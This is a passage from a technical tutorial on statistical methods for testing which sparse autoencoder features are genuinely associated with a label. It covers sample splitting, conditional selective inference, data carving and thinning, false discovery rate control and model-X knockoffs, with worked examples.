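In return, the team no longer has to know how much it searched. The full-data Bonferroni test is valid only if the team considered just 16,384 features with one score at one layer, and it doesn't account for informal searching, such as an afternoon spent reading examples. Splitting also avoids relying on extremely small p-values, which are hard to compute for features that rarely fire because the normal approximation is poor in the far tail. The team could instead shuffle the labels of the test half, which takes about 400 shuffles to reach a p-value of 0.0025, compared with more than 300,000 to reach 0.000003.

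The test half also gives an unbiased estimate of each selected feature's d, as long as the team reports all 20. If the team reports only the features that pass, the winner's curse inflates the estimates again. The feature with a true d of 0.66 would have an average estimated d of 0.79 in the test halves where it passed.

Splitting the data always leaves the same share of the information for testing, while methods that select on the full data and then correct for the selection can leave nearly all of it or almost none.

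### The luck of a single split

Two teams with the same 200 prompts can reach different conclusions because they shuffled the prompts differently before splitting them. *P-values for high-dimensional regression*, by Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2009), calls this a "p-value lottery", and *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) describes different splits giving "wildly different p-values".

Suppose the feature in the example has a measured z of exactly 4.67 on all 200 prompts. The two halves have to add up to the same total, so any split that makes the feature look stronger in the selection half makes it look weaker in the test half by the same amount. The feature needs to do well in both halves, which happens in only about one random split in five. A team that tried five seeds would have about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one split that "confirmed" the feature. Choosing the seed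 this way is another selection step, and it would also make null features look confirmed more often.

Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann propose splitting the data many times and combining the results. In each split, the analyst selects variables on one half, computes their p-values on the other, and multiplies each p-value by the number of variables selected. A variable that was not selected gets a p-value of 1. The simplest way to combine a variable's p-values is to take twice their median.

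For example, if seven splits give a feature adjusted p-values of 0.004, 0.008, 0.01, 0.02, 0.06, 0.3 and 1, the median is 0.02 and the combined p-value is 0.04. In practice an analyst would use more splits. Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann used 50 in their simulations.

The factor of two pays for the dependence between splits, which all reuse the same data. For the combined p-value to be at most $\alpha$, at least half of the individual p-values must be at most $\alpha/2$. For a null feature, the expected share of p-values that small is at most $\alpha/2$. A quantity that cannot be negative and averages at most $\alpha/2$ can reach one half with probability at most

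$$\frac{\alpha/2}{1/2} = \alpha$$

so the false positive rate stays under control however strongly the splits depend on each other. Twice the average is also valid, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that the factor of two in that rule cannot simply be reduced.

Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann prefer a more flexible rule, because twice the median gave less convincing results in their simulations. This rule takes each quantile of the p-values from the 5th percentile up, divides it by its level, and multiplies the smallest result by about 4 to correct for the search. A variable can then be significant if its p-values are very small in only a minority of splits.

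One simulation of the flexible rule used 100 observations and 200 variables, 10 of which mattered, with a fairly strong signal. A form of L1-penalised regression used alone picked 8.3 of the relevant variables on average, along with 25.6 noise variables. Multi-splitting picked 4.1 relevant variables and no noise variables. The first result is worrying for anyone who treats the nonzero weights of an L1 probe as a list of discoveries. On a real dataset of 287 DNA segments and 195 candidate sequence patterns, multi-splitting found one pattern that predicted how strongly a protein bound to the DNA, and a single split found none.

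Their theory assumes that selection almost always catches every relevant variable, because they test variables jointly in a regression, where omitting a relevant one can distort the results for the others. The team's tests of one feature at a time don't need this assumption.

Repeated splitting makes the result reproducible, but it does not always increase the test's power. In the running example, using twice the median p-value across splits would detect the feature in about 28% of datasets, against 32% for a single split. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) also notes that conservative rules for combining splits can do worse than one split. For most teams the reproducibility is worth this small loss, since readers cannot check how many seeds a team tried.

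Cross-fitting is a related method that tests on all the data. The team selects on the first half and tests on the second, swaps the halves, and combines the two results. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, use it with a classifier trained to tell two samples apart, to avoid losing sample size to a single split. Their guarantee holds for large samples and requires stability, which roughly means that changing one training example barely changes the classifier. A strict top-20 cut could violate this requirement if many features are nearly tied for 20th place. The two halves may also select different features. The combined result then describes the procedure rather than one set of features, as in nested cross-validation.

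### HypotheSAEs, a pipeline with a proper split

HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what distinguishes two sets of texts, is an example of careful data splitting with SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to three questions: which of two headlines for an article got more clicks, how many stars a Yelp restaurant review gave, and whether a speech in the US Congress came from a Republican or a Democrat.

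The pipeline first trains an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that summarise whole texts. For the speeches, the SAE had 4,096 features. The pipeline then fits an L1-penalised regression, adjusting the penalty until exactly 20 features remain. For each of these, GPT-4o reads 10 texts that activate the feature strongly and 10 that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and the pipeline keeps the description that best predicts the feature's activity on other texts. Each description, such as "asks a question directly to the reader", is a hypothesis about what predicts the label.

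All this happens on training data, except that Movva and colleagues chose the SAE's size and sparsity on a separate validation set. For the speeches, they used about 114,000 excerpts for training, 16,000 for validation and 12,000 for testing. They kept all excerpts from one speech in the same set, and allowed only one excerpt per speech in the test set. Because some headlines appeared in several experiments, they also made sure that no headline was in both the training and test sets.

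In the final test, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, reads each held-out text and marks which of the 20 descriptions apply. A regression then predicts the label from all 20 marks at once, and a hypothesis succeeds if its coefficient has a p-value below 0.0025. Across the three datasets, 45 of 60 hypotheses succeeded, 15 in each, compared with 24 of 60 for the best competing method. This is a harder test than checking the features themselves, because the written description also has to be right. The 15 hypotheses that failed may still be true, because a hypothesis can fail if it overlaps with another on the list.

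But with thousands of held-out texts, a hypothesis can succeed and still predict very little. "Discusses economic growth or growth rates" succeeded for the speeches, but excerpts that matched it were only one percentage point more likely to be Republican, and its individual AUROC was 0.50. For headlines, the individual AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.58.

The separation was also not quite perfect. Movva and colleagues compared good and bad descriptions on 10,000 held-out Yelp reviews to check that better-fitting descriptions make more predictive hypotheses, and they cite the result as a reason for how the pipeline chooses descriptions. This was a single design choice with a large, unsurprising effect, so it probably changed the count of successes very little. A bigger limitation is that they describe grouping excerpts by speech but not by speaker, so the test speeches are new, but many are presumably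 by politicians whose other speeches were in the training data.

The hypothesis most strongly associated with Republicans was that a speech "contains the phrase 'I ask unanimous consent'". Members who manage business on the floor often make this procedural request, and Republicans held the majority in both chambers during the Congress in question. The phrase may well have marked the majority party, in which case the association could weaken or reverse under a Democratic majority. Splitting these speeches could not reveal this, because Republicans held the majority in both parts, and a split cannot reveal any other confound present in both halves, such as the word "dose" in the medical prompts. A follow-up, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), lets researchers name such variables and account for them during selection,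 which helps with the confounds they have thought of and recorded.

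## Correcting for selection when no data are held out

A team that has used all 200 prompts to pick its features can still test them on those prompts if it changes what it compares their scores with. An ordinary p-value compares a feature's score with what chance would produce across all possible datasets. Conditional selective inference compares it with what chance would produce across only the datasets that would have led to the same selection. Fithian, Sun and Taylor state the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked" in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014), which sets out much of the theory.

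### Testing the top-ranked feature

Suppose the team ranks features by z, counting only features that are more active on medical prompts, and feature 9,041 comes first with a z of 4.2. For simplicity, assume the z-scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Let $\theta$ be the feature's true z, which is its average z over repeated draws of prompts and is zero if the feature is null.

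Feature 9,041 comes first whenever its z is above the runner-up's, $\ell$. If the other features keep the scores they have, the datasets that lead to the same selection are those where feature 9,041's z is above $\ell$. In those datasets its z follows a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal curve with everything below $\ell$ removed:

$$\Pr(z \ge x \mid z > \ell) = \frac{1-\Phi(x-\theta)}{1-\Phi(\ell-\theta)}$$

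The runner-up's score also varies from dataset to dataset, but a test that is valid at every value of $\ell$ is valid overall.

Setting $\theta$ to zero gives the p-value. With the runner-up at 4.0, the p-value is 0.0000133 divided by 0.0000317, or 0.42. With the runner-up at 3.0, it is 0.0000133 divided by 0.00135, or 0.01. A 90% confidence interval contains the values of $\theta$ for which 4.2 falls in the middle 90% of the truncated distribution.

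| Method | One-sided p-value | 90% interval for the true z |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.000013 | 2.6 to 5.8 |
| Bonferroni over 16,384 features | 0.22 | −0.3 to 8.7 |
| Conditional, runner-up at 4.0 | 0.42 | −10.8 to 5.2 |
| Conditional, runner-up at 3.0 | 0.01 | 1.5 to 5.8 |

The runner-up matters because feature 9,041 had to beat its score to be picked. If the runner-up scored 4.0, 42% of the null results high enough to win would have reached 4.2, so feature 9,041's 4.2 is unremarkable. If the runner-up scored 3.0, only 1% would have reached 4.2.

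When all the other features are null, the conditional test is about as strict as Bonferroni. The runner-up's z is then typically about 4.0, so a feature needs a z of 4.66 to reach a p-value of 0.05, compared with 4.52 under Bonferroni.

The two methods give different p-values when several features track the label. If the top two independent features have z-scores of 8.0 and 7.9, the Bonferroni p-value is about $10^{-11}$ and the conditional one is 0.45. A high conditional p-value is therefore not evidence that a feature is null. Testing a list of features instead of only the top one helps somewhat. If the team keeps the top 20, each only had to score higher than the 21st, so $\ell$ is the 21st feature's score. But if 50 features have strong signals, $\ell$ will also be high, and the conditional p-values can still be large.

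### The lasso and the L1 probe

The same approach works for some methods that pick features jointly. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, derived it for the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. They treat the features $X$ as fixed and the outcome $y$ as normal with known noise variance.

At the lasso's solution, the product of each selected feature with the residuals equals $\lambda$ or $-\lambda$, depending on the sign of its weight. For each unselected feature, the product lies between those two values. Once the selected set and its signs are fixed, the weights are a linear function of $y$, so these conditions are linear inequalities in $y$. The outcomes that lead to the same set and signs form a region with flat sides, $Ay \le b$.

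The coefficient being tested can be written as $\eta^\top y$, a weighted sum of the outcomes. The rest of $y$ is independent of this sum. If the rest is held fixed, $y$ can move only along a straight line, which enters the region at one value of the coefficient, $V^-$, and leaves it at another, $V^+$. The coefficient then has a normal distribution truncated to the interval from $V^-$ to $V^+$. *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018) gives a simple case with two features, where the z-statistic of the one selected feature has a standard normal distribution truncated at $-\lambda$.

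This argument also shows how to handle correlated features in a ranking. If the runner-up's z has correlation $\rho$ with the winner's, the cutoff becomes

$$\frac{z_{\text{runner-up}} - \rho\, z_{\text{winner}}}{1-\rho}$$

With scores of 4.2 and 4.0 and a correlation of 0.9, the cutoff is only 2.2. A near-duplicate in second place does little harm because the two scores rise and fall together. Each of the other features gives a cutoff, and the correction uses the highest.

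Lee and colleagues tried their method on a diabetes dataset, where the lasso selected four variables. For the strong effects, the corrected intervals were almost the same as ordinary ones, while sample splitting widened them by a factor of about 1.4. One variable lost its significance after correction. They also found that fixing the coefficients' signs as well as the selected set widens the intervals when the signal is weak. Leaving the signs unfixed requires checking every possible sign pattern, and 20 features have over a million.

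An L1 probe predicts a yes-or-no label, which is never normal, so the exact result does not apply. Taylor and Tibshirani (2016), in *Post-selection inference for L1-penalized likelihood models*, proposed an approximation. They start from the probe's nonzero weights $\hat\beta_M$ and take one step towards the fit without a penalty:

$$\bar\beta_M = \hat\beta_M + \lambda I_M^{-1} s_M$$

Here $s_M$ contains the signs of the weights, and $I_M$ is the information matrix, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. With enough data, $\bar\beta_M$ is roughly normal before selection. Selection requires each entry to be large enough to keep its sign after the penalty shrinks it, and this condition is again a set of linear inequalities.

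A probe on 16,384 features and 200 prompts is far from meeting the theory's assumptions. The theory covers a fixed number of candidates with a growing sample, and it assumes the probe kept every relevant feature. The penalty $\lambda$ must also be fixed in advance, but the team raised it until 20 features were left. In Taylor and Tibshirani's simulations with 40 observations and 60 candidates, intervals meant to miss the true value 10% of the time missed it 14% of the time. Choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation left that rate unchanged but made the median interval about five times as long.

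The method is more convincing when there are more examples than candidates. *Post-selection inference in generalized linear models via parametric programming* (2026) applied a related correction to 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not. L1 logistic regression kept 25 variables, and ordinary tests found 19 of them significant. After the correction, 13 of the 19 were still significant.

### Whether the guarantee should be conditional

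Statisticians disagree about what an interval for a selected feature should guarantee. Conditional coverage means that among the datasets that lead the team to select feature 9,041, a 90% interval contains its true value at least 90% of the time, and likewise for any other feature the team might have selected. Unconditional coverage only requires 90% on average over all datasets, whichever feature is selected. Simultaneous inference methods such as Bonferroni achieve this by making the intervals wide enough that all 16,384 are probably correct at once.

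In the simulation by Neufeld and colleagues where the true winner had a value of 4, 90% Bonferroni intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98.3% of the time. They always contained it when the right candidate won, but only 81.1% of the time when a wrong one did. The overall rate is high because a wrong candidate won in only about 9% of datasets.

Neufeld and colleagues, like Fithian, Sun and Taylor, conclude that the guarantee should be conditional. Their example is a government that tries several programmes and adopts the one with the best results. With Bonferroni intervals, the government would be most overconfident about the programme's effect when it had adopted the wrong one.

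Simultaneous inference, which Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) developed for regression, protects the analyst however the selection was made. Its main weakness is that the intervals can be wide, since basic versions correct for every candidate even when the winner is obvious. Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) focuses the correction on the winner and its close rivals. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) proposed a hybrid which, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes it, uses the conditional interval when the signal is strong and a simultaneous one otherwise. The hybrid does not guarantee conditional coverage.

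The appropriate guarantee depends on the claim. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that a claim about drug A, made because drug A won a trial, needs a conditional guarantee, while a claim about whichever treatment won may not. By the same reasoning, a team that publishes feature 9,041 as the medical-advice feature, with an effect size others will rely on, needs conditional coverage. Unconditional coverage is enough for a team comparing how well the best features in two SAEs perform. Neufeld and colleagues accept that conditional methods can leave almost no power, and that an unconditional guarantee may then be the realistic choice.

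### Carving, thinning and fission

Several methods fall between sample splitting and conditioning on a selection made from all the data. They withhold some information from the selection so that it is always available for the later test.

In data carving, the team selects on half the prompts, as in sample splitting, but tests on all of them. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be a feature's scores in the selection and test halves, and let $\ell$ be the score it had to beat in the selection half. The p-value for a null feature is

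$$\Pr(Z_1 + Z_2 \ge z_1 + z_2 \mid Z_1 > \ell)$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normals. If $\ell$ is 3.0 and the feature scores 3.5 and 1.5, carving gives a p-value of 0.049. Sample splitting uses only the 1.5 and gives 0.067. Carving is more powerful because it also uses the amount by which the feature beat the cutoff. However, each selection rule needs its own calculation, which can be difficult. *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference* (2020) extends carving to L1 logistic regression and combines many splits.

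Data thinning splits each number instead of splitting the prompts. If $Y$ is normal with known variance $\sigma^2$, the team draws noise $\zeta$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2$ and computes

$$Y^{\text{sel}} = \epsilon Y + \zeta, \qquad Y^{\text{inf}} = Y - Y^{\text{sel}}$$

The two parts are independent, and $\epsilon$ is the share of the information that goes to selection. The team can therefore apply any selection rule to $Y^{\text{sel}}$ and then run an ordinary test on $Y^{\text{inf}}$. This works even if the team has kept only a table of z-scores and not the prompts. If the scores are correlated, the noise must have the same correlations.

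Data fission drops the requirement that the parts be independent. For a normal $Y$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the team can add independent normal noise of the same variance and select features using the result, $s$. Given $s$, the original $Y$ is normal with mean $(\mu+s)/2$ and variance $\sigma^2/2$, which the team can use to test $\mu$. Fission has no advantage over thinning here, but it also works for yes-or-no labels, which thinning cannot split. The team could flip each label with a known probability, select features using the resulting labels, and test with the distribution of the true labels given the resulting ones. Neufeld and colleagues warn that this last step can be surprisingly hard.

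A recent variant from Perry and Witten (2026), *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, needs only p-values. It splits a p-value $p$ into $\sqrt{p}$ and $\sqrt{p}\,U$, where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and flips a coin to decide which one to use for selection. If $p$ is uniform for a null feature, the part used for selection and the remaining part are independent and uniform too, so the remaining part is a valid p-value after selection. The guarantee for a selected feature assumes that different features' p-values are independent, although Perry and Witten also have a version of their carving test for dependent p-values.

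This method is poor at picking the single best feature out of 16,384. A real feature with a p-value of 0.0000015 has a $\sqrt{p}$ of 0.0012, while the smallest selection p-value among the null features is typically around 0.00006. The real feature would rank first only about 2.5% of the time. Keeping a longer list, or using more than half of the information for selection, would make it more likely to be selected.

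### How well these methods suit SAE features

Most of the exact results require normal data, but SAE activations are mostly zero. A difference in means over 100 prompts per class may still be close to normal for a feature that fires often. For rare features the approximation can fail badly, because the conditional p-value is a ratio of two tail areas. In the earlier dataset with 20 medical prompts and 980 others, a null feature that fires on 10 prompts has a z of about 6.5 if three of them are medical. The normal approximation gives this a probability of about one in 20 billion, but the true probability is about one in 1,400. Rare features also produce exact ties, and if two independent features tie for first place, the conditional p-value is 1.

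Neufeld and colleagues tested several corrections on gene counts from single blood cells, which have a similar excess of zeros. They took cells of one type, had an algorithm divide them into two groups, and tested 1,000 genes for differences between the groups. There should have been almost none. Thinning improved on the uncorrected p-values, but they were still too small, probably because the counts did not follow the assumed distribution. A conditional method that assumes normal data did reasonably well, but it did much worse after slight changes to how they built the dataset. With two real cell types, the uncorrected tests flagged 800 genes and the corrected ones between 644 and 714.

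Informal selection is a bigger obstacle for many interpretability studies. Conditioning on a selection requires a rule that determines which other datasets would have led to the same selection. A researcher who read the top examples for 50 features and kept the ones that made sense has no such rule. Thinning and fission allow informal selection if the researcher sees only the selection part of the data, but real prompts and activations don't come with the noise distribution needed for this split. Simultaneous intervals also allow informal selection if they cover every feature, layer and score the researcher might have reported.

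Even when the assumptions hold, intervals that condition on a selection made using all the data can be very wide. If the winner beats the runner-up by a small gap $g$, the lower end of the 90% interval is about $3/g$ below the runner-up's score. Gaps close to zero are common enough to make the average of $1/g$ infinite, so the expected width is infinite. Neufeld and colleagues cite a general proof of this by Kivaranovic and Leeb (2021).

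Adding randomness to the selection avoids the problem. Bakshi and colleagues choose a set of $k$ winners at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the set's total score. They know the selection probabilities exactly, so they can correct for them without describing the selection event geometrically. In one of their examples with normal data, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs, although the randomised selection was nearly as good as taking the true top $k$. However, two teams with the same data may report different features.

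For most SAE studies, writing another few hundred prompts is easier than justifying these assumptions. The methods would be most useful when positive examples are scarce, such as when there are only a few dozen recorded cases of a rare failure, but the normal approximation is also least reliable then.

### Automating the correction

Until recently, a statistician had to work out the selection event by hand for each new selection method. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a library called AutoSI. The user writes the selection method as ordinary array code. AutoSI runs that code along the line of datasets on which only the test statistic changes, and stores every intermediate quantity as a ratio of polynomials in the statistic. At each comparison, maximum or sort, it records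 the range of the statistic over which the outcome stays the same. Together these ranges give the truncation region.

Katsuoka and colleagues demonstrate AutoSI on marginal screening, which scores features one at a time much as the team did, and on the lasso with a fixed penalty. They also apply it to a lasso tuned by three-fold cross-validation, which leads to polynomial inequalities of degree 12 and had been beyond earlier exact methods. AutoSI still requires a normally distributed outcome with known covariance and a deterministic algorithm, so it does not cover yes-or-no labels or a language model that picks features by reading examples.

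Other work applies selective inference to the outputs of neural networks. Duy, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2021), in *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Neural Network-based Image Segmentation by Selective Inference*, showed that a trained network could find an "object" in an image of pure noise, that an ordinary test could give this object a tiny p-value, and that conditioning on the network's output corrected the error. Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, study a setting closer to SAEs, in which they pass data through a fixed, pretrained encoder, cluster the results, and test for differences between the clusters. Their theory covers piecewise linear encoders, including the ReLU encoder of an SAE. The encoder must have been trained on independent data, which would often be true of a public SAE. But they also assume that the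 input is normally distributed with known covariance, and nobody has a comparable noise model for text.

No published study appears to have applied conditional selective inference to SAE features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) instead uses sample splitting, dividing 1,200 text sequences into one part for training the SAE, one for scoring features and one for testing them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) aims to limit the false discovery rate across a list of features, without giving a conditional guarantee for each. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the wider field, still lists tests that account for screening thousands of neurons as something statisticians could develop.

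## Limiting false discoveries in a list of selected features

Conditional p-values judge one selected feature at a time. A team that reports a long list can often tolerate a few null features in it, as long as it knows roughly how many to expect. The false discovery rate (FDR) measures this. If the team reports $R$ features and $V$ of them are null, then

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,\,1)}\right]$$

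The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average, over repeated datasets, of the fraction of selected features that are false discoveries. This fraction counts as zero when no features are selected.

Without correction for multiple testing, most of the selected features can be false discoveries. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives the example of a study with about 10,000 features, 100 of which have a real association with the treatment. If the study tests each feature at the 5% level and detects all 100, about 495 of the 9,900 null features will also pass, so about 83% of the list will be false discoveries.

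### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the FDR in 1995, along with a procedure that keeps it below a target $q$. The team sorts the p-values of its $m$ features from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then reports the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. Here is an example with ten features and a target of 0.1:

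| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

The procedure reports four features. The third-ranked feature misses its own threshold, but the team keeps it because the fourth-ranked feature passes. Bonferroni at the same level would require a p-value of 0.01 or less and keep only two features.

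The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of false discoveries in the list. If all ten features were null, about $10 \times 0.04 = 0.4$ of them would have a p-value below 0.04. Four features pass at that level, so the estimated share is 0.4 out of 4, or 0.1. The procedure picks the longest list whose estimated share is within the target.

Benjamini-Hochberg finds many more real features than Bonferroni when there are many to find. Suppose 50 of the 16,384 features have a true d of 0.66, the rest are null, and all are independent. With 200 prompts, Bonferroni at the 5% level would find about 25 of the 50 and usually no null features. Benjamini-Hochberg with a target of 10% would lower the z a feature needs from 4.67 to about 3.6, so it would find about 43 of the 50, along with about five null features. If only one feature were real, the two methods would be almost equally strict.

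The correction removes very few significant results when there is a real effect in nearly every test. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applied it to tests in layers of Gemma-2-2B, each comparing the effect of ablating a group of features with that of ablating random groups of the same size. After the correction, the difference was significant in all 26 layers for one family of SAEs and in 24 of 25 for another.

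The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, not to every subset of it. If 90 features in a list of 100 are correctly selected and respond to the word "dose", the list can meet a 10% target even if the other ten, on unrelated subjects, are all false. A team that reads the examples and publishes only the most interesting features therefore cannot assume that the 10% guarantee applies to them.

The guarantee also depends on how the p-values are related. It holds if they are independent or have positive regression dependence, which roughly means that when a null feature's p-value is higher, the others tend to be higher too. *Improving the adjusted Benjamini--Hochberg method using e-values in knockoff-assisted variable selection* (2026) gives the second condition for a close variant of the procedure. Carlson argues that the dependence among SAE features is too complicated for such conditions.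 Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proposed a version that works under any dependence, but it divides $q$ by $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}$. With 16,384 features this sum is 10.3, so a 10% target becomes about as strict as a 1% target.

Even when the guarantee holds, correlation can make the share of false discoveries in an individual list differ greatly from the average. An FDR of 10% could mean that one-tenth of every list is false, or that nine lists in ten contain no false discoveries and the tenth is entirely false.

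### Allowing a fixed number of false features

Carlson estimates the dependence from the data and offers a different guarantee, that the chance of reporting $k$ or more null features is at most $\alpha$. With $k = 1$, this is Bonferroni's guarantee.

The method is for economists with open-ended survey answers or other texts from an experiment. The analyst runs each text through a language model with a public SAE and records whether each feature fires anywhere in the text, then compares the share of texts in which each feature fires between the treated and control groups.

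To set the cutoff, the analyst draws one random normal number for each text. For each feature, the analyst then multiplies each text's deviation from the average by that text's number and adds up the results. These sums imitate the scores that chance alone would produce. All features share the same random number for a given text, so the scores of near-duplicate features rise and fall together as they do in the real data. The analyst repeats this many times and records the $k$-th largest score each time. The cutoff is the value that only a share $\alpha$ of these recorded scores exceed. Once some features have passed, further rounds can lower the cutoff.

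In one application, with 12,005 features and 1,033 responses, the method selected 2 features with $k = 1$ and 11 with $k = 5$. Four of those 11 features, over a third, could be false without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee does limit how often a list contains five or more false features, which an FDR target doesn't.

The method's theory assumes a large sample and a small $k$. With $p$ features and $n$ texts, it requires $k^8 \ln^5(pn)/n$ to approach zero as $n$ grows. In the application above, this quantity exceeds 1,000 even with $k = 1$, so the theorem provides little assurance at that sample size. The placebo check that Carlson recommends is a better safeguard. The analyst assigns treatment labels at random and finds the value of $k$ at which false discoveries start to accumulate.

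Carlson applied the framework only to text, though it could also use SAE features from audio or images. In a randomised experiment, a feature that passes is evidence that the treatment changed the texts. The team with 200 medical and non-medical prompts can't draw that kind of conclusion, because nobody assigned the topics at random.

### Unrelated to the label, or redundant given the other features

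All these tests compare two groups one feature at a time, so they use the marginal definition of a null feature, which is a feature unrelated to the label. Under the conditional definition, a feature is null if it adds no information about the label given the other features. The two definitions can disagree when features are correlated.

Suppose feature A has a d of 1.0 and feature B is A plus unrelated noise, with a correlation of 0.9 between them within each class. B then has a d of 0.9 and will pass any marginal test with enough prompts. But B adds no information about the label once A is known, so B is null under the conditional definition. If B were an exact copy of A, each would be redundant given the other, so both would be null under that definition even though either one predicts the label well.

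A feature that is unrelated to the label can also be non-null under the conditional definition. Suppose feature A's activation rises with both medical content and prompt length, while feature C tracks only length. If length doesn't differ between medical and other prompts, C is unrelated to the label. But subtracting C from A removes the part due to length and leaves a cleaner signal of medical content, so C helps predict the label when A is also available.

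### Why more data can make a list less useful

Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) show in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* how the marginal definition causes trouble in large studies. They analyse randomised trials with outcomes recorded as images or video. They pass the recordings through a vision model, train an SAE on its activations, and look for features that differ between the treated and control groups.

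An SAE never separates concepts perfectly, so a treatment that changes one concept will also slightly shift the features for other concepts. In one simulation, one feature carries the whole effect and every other feature picks up 1% of it. A feature's average z grows with the square root of the sample size, while the Bonferroni cutoff stays fixed, so with enough data every feature passes. In the medical example, a feature with a true d of 0.02 has an average z of 0.14 with 100 prompts per class. With 200,000 per class, the average rises to 6.3, and the feature will almost certainly pass.

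Such a feature really is associated with the label, so reporting it is not an error under either Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg. It counts as a false finding only if the researcher wants one feature for each thing the treatment changed.

Mencattini and colleagues' solution, Neural Effect Search, moves towards the conditional definition. It tests every feature with a Bonferroni correction, keeps the one with the largest effect, adjusts the others for it, and repeats the test until no feature passes. They prove that with enough data the procedure returns exactly one feature per affected outcome. The proof assumes that the SAE almost separates the outcomes, which they call their strongest assumption.

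Tests of Neural Effect Search used simulated trials built from photographs of faces, where the affected outcomes were attributes such as wearing a hat or glasses. With two real effects, all the methods eventually found the right features as the sample grew, but only Neural Effect Search avoided a collapse in precision, the share of reported features that were right. Even when told that there were exactly two effects, the other methods found the stronger one but then often chose a feature that had picked up part of it, and missed the weaker one.

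They also analysed a real trial in which biologists filmed ants exposed to a treatment or a control substance. There were only 44 videos, so they dropped the Bonferroni correction. The method returned two of the SAE's 4,608 features. One responded to grooming, which earlier studies with hand-labelled behaviour had found that the treatment affected. It predicted grooming better than any other feature, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.398. The other responded to a colour mark in the background that happened to correlate with the treatment.

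At an uncorrected 5% level, about 230 of 4,608 null features would pass by chance, so the main evidence for the grooming result is its agreement with the earlier studies. Mencattini and colleagues count the background feature as a success, because the difference exists in the dataset and an expert can dismiss it. A colour mark is easy to dismiss, but a confound in text may be much harder to spot.

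### How model-X knockoffs work

Barber and Candès (2015) and Candès and colleagues (2018) developed knockoffs, which control the FDR under the conditional definition. The analyst makes a fake copy of every feature and reports the features that predict the label clearly better than their copies do. The "model-X" version needs a model of the features, $X$, but not of how the label depends on them.

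The analyst makes the copies without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. For example, the copy of a "dose" feature must be as strongly correlated with the "doctor" feature as the original is. If the features are normal with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the analyst can compute

$$\tilde{X} = X(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + U L^\top, \qquad L L^\top = 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S$$

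where $U$ contains independent standard normal noise and $S$ is a diagonal matrix. If every feature has variance 1, the correlation between feature $j$ and its copy is $1 - s_j$, where $s_j$ is its entry in $S$. Larger entries make the copies easier to tell from the originals, but near-duplicate features limit how large they can be. If all the entries are equal, a single near-duplicate pair can force every copy to be almost identical to its original, and then even a useful feature can't clearly beat its copy.

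Next, the analyst trains an L1 probe on the features and copies together, and compares the size of each feature's weight with that of its copy:

$$W_j = |w_j| - |\tilde{w}_j|$$

Swapping a null feature with its copy does not change the distribution of the data, so its $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. A useful feature tends to have a positive $W_j$. The number of features with $W_j \le -t$ is therefore an estimate of the number of null features with $W_j \ge t$.

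The usual version, called knockoff+, sets the threshold $\tau$ to the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and reports every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$. For example, if 30 features are at or above 0.5 and two are at or below −0.5, the ratio is 3/30, which meets a target of 0.1. The added 1 makes the guarantee hold exactly in finite samples. It also means that with a target of 0.1, the method either reports at least ten features or reports none. With a target of 0.05 the minimum is 20.

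### Knockoffs on a sentiment task

Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar applied this method to SAE features in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (November 2025), using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The model was Pythia-70M, a small language model, with an SAE of 32,768 features. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, because estimating the covariance reliably requires more sentences than features. This filter ignores the labels, so it introduces no selection bias. With a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features.

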